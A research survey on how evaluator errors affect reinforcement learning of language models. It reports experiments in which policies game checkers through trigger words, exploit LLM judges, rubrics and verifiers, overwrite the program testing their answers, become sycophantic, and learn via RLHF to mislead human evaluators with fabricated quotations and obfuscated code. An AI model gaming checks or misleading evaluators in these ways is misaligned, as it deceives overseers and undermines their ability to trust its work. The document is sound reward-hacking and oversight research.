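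Random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as delay it if the developer penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. With this penalty, the final accuracy depends on the gap between the expected rewards of correct and wrong outputs, which random errors shrink to J. On a hard question with 0.1% correct answers at the start and a penalty strength of 0.1, a perfect evaluator leads to 96% correct answers, while random errors with a = b = 0.2 reduce this to 29%. In the experiments in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi think these losses exceed what the simple equation predicts because of the drift penalty and the fixed amount of training, although some of the loss may come from an unusual training setting.

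A developer who knows the two error rates can undo this effect without knowing which labels are wrong. In the example, reducing the penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.06 restores the 96%, because it shrinks the penalty by the same factor as the reward gap. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used a related correction for a checker that rejected correct answers in certain formats. They estimated its false negative rate by sending about 10% of its rejections to a second checker, and the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2.

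Even when errors are random, J does not fully determine their effect on training. Rad and colleagues compared two evaluators, both with J = 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Their equation suggests that false positives do more harm when wrong answers are common because frequent false rewards add more variation in the rewards. For example, if 80% of answers are wrong, an evaluator with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 gives correct answers an average advantage of 0.82 over wrong ones. Swapping the two rates reduces it to 0.63.

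### Errors that a policy can exploit

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always determine the right answer. They set the difficulty so that two models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Training lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. They then introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker and tested each trained model on 500 new sums.

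| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
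| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model scored 3.4 points lower when trained with the checker that approved half of all wrong answers at random. It ended far below its starting score when trained with the checker that approved "python", although that checker's false positive rate was very low at the beginning of training.

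When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models began with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly. Since almost every answer now earned a reward, the reward no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stopped improving. When the trigger word was "python", the reward reinforced a whole way of answering that was useless for the task. The models wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by a made-up result. For the sum above, the result was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

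Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the policy's other outputs. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Four of these phrases show how the result depends on both the conditional advantage and how common the phrase was before training.

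| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the instructions over and over without answering. The phrase "Let me verify" was about equally unhelpful but rarer, and the model learned to solve the sums before it learned the phrase.

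In simple theory, if blind-spot outputs score the same as correct ones, the ratio between them should stay the same throughout training. With 12.8% of outputs containing "reason step by" and about 16% correct, blind-spot outputs should have ended up as at most 44% of the approved outputs, but they made up nearly all of them. The calculation treats each output separately, whereas a network that learns a phrase on one question can use it on every other question. Correct arithmetic is harder to learn, so the network probably learned the trigger phrase faster.

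A lower error rate can make the result worse. One of the checkers approved answers within a set distance of the right number, above or below. Egashira and colleagues cut this range in half so that the checker approved errors on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on both sides leave the model centered on the right answer, while errors on one side push it steadily toward numbers that are too high or too low.

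False negatives were much less harmful, even when they were systematic. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Both models could get rewards for correct answers by avoiding the checker's mistakes, whereas a false positive rewards a model for exploiting the mistake.

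Occasional access to a perfect checker helped, but how often the policy needed it depended on the error. When the error stalled training, as with "Certainly", using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the stall into a delay. With "python", accuracy still collapsed at that rate, and Egashira and colleagues prevented the collapse only by using the perfect checker on every second step. Over 500 steps, this meant checking 64,000 answers perfectly instead of 12,800. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning. The faulty checker then approved every answer, which provided no training signal, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

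### Flaws that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues chose triggers that were easy to study, and a real evaluator's mistakes may be harder for a policy to find. But policies do find flaws by themselves. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, describes an agent trained on search tasks using the tests' automatic checker. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its answers, which led the checker's language-model judge to approve wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answer fixed the problem, but only after the developers had noticed it.

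Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared simple rules for matching mathematical answers with language models that judged whether two answers were equivalent. According to Egashira and colleagues, the language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, and training with them produced worse final results. Gupta and Joshi report that with one language model that Huang and colleagues had trained as a judge, the reward and the true accuracy diverged at about step 450.

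Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of concentration during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, and the policy gained credit for additional criteria as its score improved. Gupta and Joshi report that the undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65% during training under a weak judge, but showed no such trend under a strong one. Even with the strong judge, judges that did not use the criteria preferred the model from before training on 78% of questions, which suggests that the list left out much of what makes an answer good.

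Models can also exploit errors in evaluators that are programs. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, trained models to find a logical rule that explains a set of examples. Their checker only tested whether the rule gave the right label for each example, so a model could pass by listing the labels. With this checker, the true score stalled from about step 250 while the reward kept rising. When they replaced it with a checker that distinguished rules from lists of labels, the gap between reward and true score stayed near zero.

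### Systematic errors that did less harm

Some systematic errors have no feature that a policy can exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a popular set of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that stricter tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. Training with the leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points. The policy also did not produce more of the falsely approved programs over 800 steps. A missing test is usually specific to one problem, so a program that passes because of it probably won't help with the next one.

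Wrong answer keys do more damage, but less than an easy trigger. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only 5%. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a checker's verdict directly in training.) Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built such an answer key from a model's own mistakes, and 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

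The policies that Zhu and Kang trained on keys of this kind did not collapse. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. The damage was larger when measured over several attempts at each problem, where the policy solved fewer problems than before training. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Knowing how many labels were wrong was enough with random errors, but here they had to recheck the labels.

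An answer key full of random answers was worse still, with performance collapsing completely, according to Egashira and colleagues. A policy almost never hits on a random answer, so nearly everything it produces earns 0 and it has nothing to learn from. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the idea that random errors are mild. In the formula, b is close to 1, and both a and J are close to 0. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* states the general condition that a label affects training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. A key made of plausible mistakes meets this condition more often than one made of random numbers.

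A policy may take many training steps to exploit an error, or never exploit it. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A run that stopped after 60 steps would have shown no sign that any of the eight could be exploited.

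Whether a model finds a checker's error can depend on what the model tends to write before training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word "python", so it learned just as it would have with a perfect checker. But this model did worse than the others when the checker approved numbers close to the right one, because it could already produce near misses. The researchers also tried a checker that approved any answer of a certain length. Most policies had difficulty producing answers of that length, and the false positive rate usually stayed below 30%.

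A model can learn to cheat from another model's examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) let models overwrite the program that tested their answers. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then trained six models on another model's sample solutions, only 1.2% of which used this cheat. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

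Overall accuracy still matters, even though it doesn't determine the result. Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *VerifyBench* that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In Lv and colleagues' experiments on open-ended questions, policies trained with reward models of 85% and 75% accuracy performed nearly equally well, but a reward model with 65% accuracy produced a clearly worse policy.

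### Whether a strong model outgrows its evaluator's errors

A model with more knowledge than its evaluator may not copy the evaluator's mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker model and found that the strong model could be more accurate than the weaker one. The hope is that people could supervise models more capable than themselves in the same way.

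*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. A strong model already has a concept of a correct answer, so giving correct answers is a simpler pattern for it to learn than the teacher's individual mistakes. In support of this, Burns and colleagues found that the student recovered more of the truth if it first had some unsupervised training on material related to the task, which probably made the right concept more prominent.

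This explanation also limits the hope, because training also favors errors that follow a short rule. Harris and colleagues write that the student in the experiments by Burns and colleagues avoided some of the teacher's errors but not all. They give sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as an example of an error that survives. "Agree with the user" is a very short rule, and an evaluator who likes agreement rewards it across many questions.

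Another approach is to find the wrong labels during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction term to each comparison between two outputs, so that training can treat a label as an exception instead of changing the reward model's scores to fit it. This limits each label's influence on the reward model. If the limit is 0.1, a label to which the reward model assigns a 10% probability has a ninth of its normal influence.

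Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method can identify the wrong labels and learn the right rewards, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. A blind spot that affects a constant 2% of labels fails this condition, because the errors grow as fast as the total. Such errors also wouldn't look like exceptions if the evaluators misjudged every output of the same kind in the same way. In simulated robot tasks, the method still outperformed ordinary training when the evaluators were systematically shortsighted, giving too much weight to the end of a clip. So it can help outside the conditions of the proof, at least when the evaluators' judgments are still partly accurate.

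### Flagged and unflagged errors

Gupta and Joshi list no experiment that compares flagged, random and confident errors at the same error rate. Two experiments approximate parts of this comparison.

In the first, a variation by Egashira and colleagues, the faulty checker approved wrong answers containing "python" only some of the time. When it approved 80% of them, training slowed considerably but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps. When the checker approved 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training went nearly as well as with a perfect checker. At that rate, a wrong answer with the word earned half a point on average, the same as if a developer had recognized the problem and halved the reward for flagged answers.

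This suggests that even a rough discount can prevent a collapse, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment reduced the reward randomly and involved no flag. Unlike the faulty checker, a developer's discount would also lower the reward for correct answers that happened to contain the word.

In the second, Harris and colleagues kept the wrong rewards and changed only what the model was told about them. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, the developer describes an ideal evaluator instead, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want. They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while wrongly agreeing with the user earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated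 evaluator was.

| Description of the evaluator in training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled among the examples | 47.6% | 48.4% |

Before training, the model agreed with 47.4% of wrong answers. Shuffled descriptions did not help, so the benefit came from matching each description to the right example, not from the extra text. This fits the claim that an error does less harm if someone records it before training. However, the result was unreliable, as the method worked in only six of nine runs.

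In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entirely on politically slanted articles. Before this training, 82.0% of the model's answers were even-handed. The share fell to 49.8% after training on the articles alone, and to 64.8% when the articles came with accurate descriptions of their slant. The descriptions therefore prevented a little less than half of the damage, while leaving the articles out would have prevented all of it. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as showing only the direction of the effect.

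Both experiments started from errors that the researchers had designed, so neither shows how a developer could discover an unknown one.

### How far the results carry

Most of this evidence comes from a few models and one subject. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi also warn that several central results rest on a single run or on one pairing of policy and judge.

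Egashira and colleagues' results are more robust than most in this respect. The same pattern appeared in three repetitions with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with OLMo3-32B, which is not a Qwen model. But all of these experiments concern decimal sums and checker mistakes that depend on a single visible feature. Egashira and colleagues note that real checkers can have several faults at once, and that their errors may depend on the question as well as the answer.

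Combining two faults in the checker affected the two models differently. When the checker both approved answers containing "Certainly" and rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo, trained with the same checker, collapsed completely, although neither fault alone had made it collapse.

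## Experiments with people: do evaluators notice when they are being misled?

Most of the evaluators in the training experiments were programs or models, which return a verdict even when they are poorly equipped to judge. A person can instead hesitate, look again or ask a colleague. For unrecognized incompetence to be a serious problem with human evaluators, people would have to approve wrong outputs with confidence, and training would have to make this more common. There is little evidence on either point. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list checking work beyond one's own expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. They write that the cognitive and social properties of the judgments used in training remain "strikingly under-examined".

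### More approval without more correct answers

In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once with a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other model wrote Python programs. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated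 with people's verdicts almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

In the final evaluation, 35 readers had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten programmers had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Each dataset had 250 questions. The evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

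| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. If each output received one judgment, the increases are uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, so it is fairly clear that the rates rose but not by how much.

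After training, the first model invented more believable quotations and statistics, and it stopped defending one answer and then switching to the other. The second wrote programs so tangled that evaluators struggled to read them and had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let evaluators spot the mistake. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

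Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. After a trial of ten items each, Wen and colleagues had already dropped people who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or worked carelessly, which left 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers.

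They also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong outputs misled people far less. On the reading task, training had not improved these models' explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "I'm not sure". So people did doubt arguments that looked weak, but training for approval removed the signs of weakness without removing the errors.

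A confident tone is a poor substitute for those signs. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Wen and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the internal activity of the models they studied, using a small classifier called a probe. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had sabotaged, but the probe did little better than guessing on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

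### What the evaluators said about their confidence

The evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only 75% and 100% as approval, and "I'm not sure" counted as rejection. Every false positive is therefore a wrong output that an evaluator approved with at least 75% confidence. After the model's training, readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75%, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to call any program free of bugs.

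Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage answers of 50%. The programmers' payments show how strong that pressure was.

| Programmer's answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay for a pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

A programmer with no idea whether the code worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for admitting ignorance. A payment scheme can instead make honesty the best policy. Let q be the stated probability that the output is correct, and let the outcome be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a payment of

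$10 × (1 − (q − outcome)²)

an undecided evaluator earns $7.50 for answering 50% and can expect only $5 for claiming certainty.

The payments were the same before and after training, so they can't easily explain the change. They also make the programmers' caution more impressive, because someone who was 75% sure could expect $7 for claiming to be certain but only $3.50 for an honest answer. A developer who kept the programmers' confidence ratings would have had some warning about the programs. The readers gave less warning, since they became more certain of wrong answers even though they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whether they claimed 75% or 100%.

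### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments. They found that in the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they repeated the training, the policy ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

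A reward model that can't see the passage will approve right and wrong answers about equally often. In Rad and colleagues' equation, this puts J near zero, so the share of correct answers should not change. Training could improve only the persuasiveness of the argument.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the full passage explains most of the improvement, while the newer model or the new prompts seem to have been enough to stop the decline.

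Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check long texts in the time they have. This reply has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read and their readers had three. But the paper did not mention the restriction, and a developer who noticed it in an ordinary training run would probably treat it as a bug.

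The criticism also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues retrained the policy in only one of the three setups and did not repeat the evaluation with people. For the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not test this. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

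Both results fit the theory that blind spots matter most when correct answers are hard to find, as they were without the passage. The rise of about 24 points in false positives is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary tasks, but it may be a better guide to tasks that neither the model nor the evaluator can solve. Chandna and colleagues' criticism does not change the finding that people approved about two-thirds of the persuasive wrong answers.

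Another experiment found that approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These measurements describe the language of the answers, so they do not show how many people would have believed something false.

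### Justifications and doubts

Developers could ask evaluators to justify their verdicts, hoping this will help them notice bad ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how reliable such reasons are. Fifty paid annotators each compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. The annotators noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

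One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not have identified them by length or writing time.

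Some people may have noticed more than they reported. Several justifications matched the original choice instead of the swapped one, and nine people who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. As Wu points out, this doesn't affect training, because the database contains the same label either way. Many of the pairs were also probably close in quality, which is a more serious reservation. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and people can easily lose track of a choice they barely cared about. The experiment shows that people defend verdicts they did not give, but it doesn't show that they are unable to judge the answers.

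Close pairs still matter for training. Wu trained reward models with 30% of the preference labels reversed. Reversing the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop Wu considers unlikely to trigger any quality check.

People also approve some bad reasoning while feeling unsure. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated how logical fallacious arguments were and how confident they were in those ratings. They rated hasty generalizations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases, as relatively logical, but with relatively low confidence. They rated slippery slopes and appeals to the majority as less logical, and with more confidence. Recording confidence would therefore have helped flag some of the mistaken approvals. Language models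 tended to be more confident about the fallacies they rated as more logical, so low confidence would have been a worse guide to their errors.

### Whether experts ask for help

Medicine is a useful comparison because physicians in doubt can order a test or consult a colleague. Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues studied this in a 2013 *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, which Meyer and Singh discuss in *Bold and Wrong*, an episode of a CRICO podcast on patient safety. The researchers gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder, and revealed the details of each case in stages. After each stage, the physicians named possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the decisive test results, they also listed any further tests, opinions, referrals or reference materials they wanted.

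The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder ones. They requested reference materials more often for the harder cases, but generally did not request more tests or consultations. More confident physicians requested fewer tests.

Many plans for human oversight depend on evaluators passing on the items they doubt. The physicians' average confidence ratings give an idea of how well this would work. Suppose there are equal numbers of easier and harder cases, and that confidence varies around each average with a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure invented for this example. Suppose also that confidence is unrelated to accuracy among cases of the same difficulty. If a hospital sends every case rated below 6 to a specialist, it refers 42% of the harder cases and 27% of the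 easier ones. The share of wrong diagnoses falls only from 69% among all cases to 67% among those the hospital keeps.

Raising the confidence cutoff does not solve the problem. To catch 90% of the harder cases, the hospital would have to reroute every case with a confidence rating below about 9, including 81% of the easier ones. Someone who knew which cases were hard could do much better without the physicians' ratings. Rerouting the same number of cases as in the first example, but only harder ones, would reduce the share of wrong diagnoses to 56%.

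Evaluators' requests for help may be no better than their confidence ratings at revealing errors. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which internal medicine residents wanted to consult additional resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate, and average confidence accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Yet residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and said they had put more effort into them. They seem to have noticed the difficulty without doubting their diagnoses. If the same is true of people who label AI outputs, asking them how hard an output was to judge might reveal errors that a confidence rating misses.

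Written cases are an artificial test, since a physician cannot examine the patient and mistakes harm nobody. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* followed real patients and found a similar mismatch. Physicians did not use statistically significantly more diagnostic resources on patients who ended up with a vague diagnosis than on those who received a specific one. A vague diagnosis is close to an abstention, so in these cases physicians recorded their doubt without having investigated more.

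Meyer thinks physicians are poorly calibrated partly because they often never learn what happened to a patient. Weather forecasters get constant feedback, which helps them match their confidence to their accuracy. A developer can give evaluators similar feedback on outputs whose correctness is known. This is harder to do with outputs that nobody can yet check, and good calibration on known outputs may not carry over to them.

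### Experts with more time and better tools

People who work for a few minutes at a fixed price probably make mistakes that a specialist with more time would avoid. A better tool alone can also reduce mistakes. In the trial reported in *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*, 59 clinicians looked up answers to medical questions, sometimes with a local reference tool and sometimes with other websites. With the local tool, the odds of a correct answer were 6.2 times as high, which would raise a 50% success rate to 86%. The clinicians also found answers faster and felt more confident, but were less often confident in a wrong answer. Confidence and accuracy can therefore rise together when people have a better way to check.

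Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, and they asked only whether an output was right or wrong. They suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. To score the evaluators, they used answers to the reading questions from three to five people and an average of 34 tests per programming problem, all written without a time limit. Anyone with enough time could have caught most of the errors the evaluators missed, so the measured error rates probably overstate those of careful experts on the same material.

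The physicians were working in their own field, yet they were nearly as confident about cases that almost all of them got wrong as about the others, so expertise may not be enough for evaluators to notice their errors. More time would help only with errors that further checking can reveal. Researchers need to know the right answer to score an evaluator, so experiments of this kind leave out outputs that no expert can check.

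## Panels of evaluators: when averaging removes errors and when it does not

A developer can ask several evaluators to judge the same output and go with the majority. If one evaluator is confidently wrong, the others can outvote it, even when nobody knows who made the mistake. This makes majority voting a strong reply to the worry about unrecognized incompetence.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem behind this reply in 1785. Suppose that n evaluators judge independently and that each is right with probability p. If n is odd, then

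P(majority is right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k evaluators out of n. Nine evaluators who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 90% of the time. With 25 evaluators the figure is 98%, and it approaches certainty as the panel grows. If p is below one half, voting makes things worse. Nine evaluators who are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict only 27% of the time.

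### What a shared blind spot does to the vote

The theorem assumes that the evaluators err independently. Suppose instead that nine evaluators share a blind spot and are all wrong about the same 20% of items. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each evaluator's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority is now right on about 80% of items instead of 90%, and adding evaluators with the same blind spot cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

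| Vote | Share of items | Share of these verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 44% | 45% |
| Split | 56% | 0.4% |

A developer would trust the unanimous verdicts and recheck the split ones. In this example, the developer would then recheck almost only correct verdicts and train on nearly all the wrong ones. Real evaluators rarely share their mistakes so completely, but the example shows why agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the evaluators could have disagreed.

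*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error that more votes remove from the error that they leave in place. Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that a single vote on that question is right. The chance that m votes produce a different majority from the one that unlimited votes would produce is at most

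exp(−2m × (p − 1/2)²)

If 99 independent votes each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is wrong at most 0.04% of the time. If that chance is 30%, the majority is wrong at least 99.96% of the time. Both cases typically produce a split of about 69 to 30, so the developer cannot tell them apart by counting votes. Adding votes corrects for occasional mistakes, but it does not help on questions where most votes are wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that finding those questions generally takes information from outside the vote.

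### How many votes a panel is worth

Most panels fall somewhere between full independence and a completely shared blind spot. A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, puts a number on this:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong about the same items. Averaging independent votes reduces variance, and correlation cancels part of that reduction. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation never raises this number above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation is 0.58 and the nine evaluators are equivalent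 to 1.6 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests asked about the logical relation between short texts, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Each item in these three had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer. The fourth test, RewardBench, asked which of two chatbot answers was better and had fixed answers.

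| Test | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge is a little unfair, since a developer needs the right answers to know which judge is best. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and voting added 4.5 points. It would have added about 26 points if the judges had been independent. Other researchers may have reported more favorable results because they used the average judge as the baseline. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues (2024), who recommended panels of small models, made this comparison.

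On MNLI, unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, and split verdicts 36.9%. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. The judges were especially prone to labeling items as contradictions. "Contradiction" made up about half of the wrong labels on the 51 items, but was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

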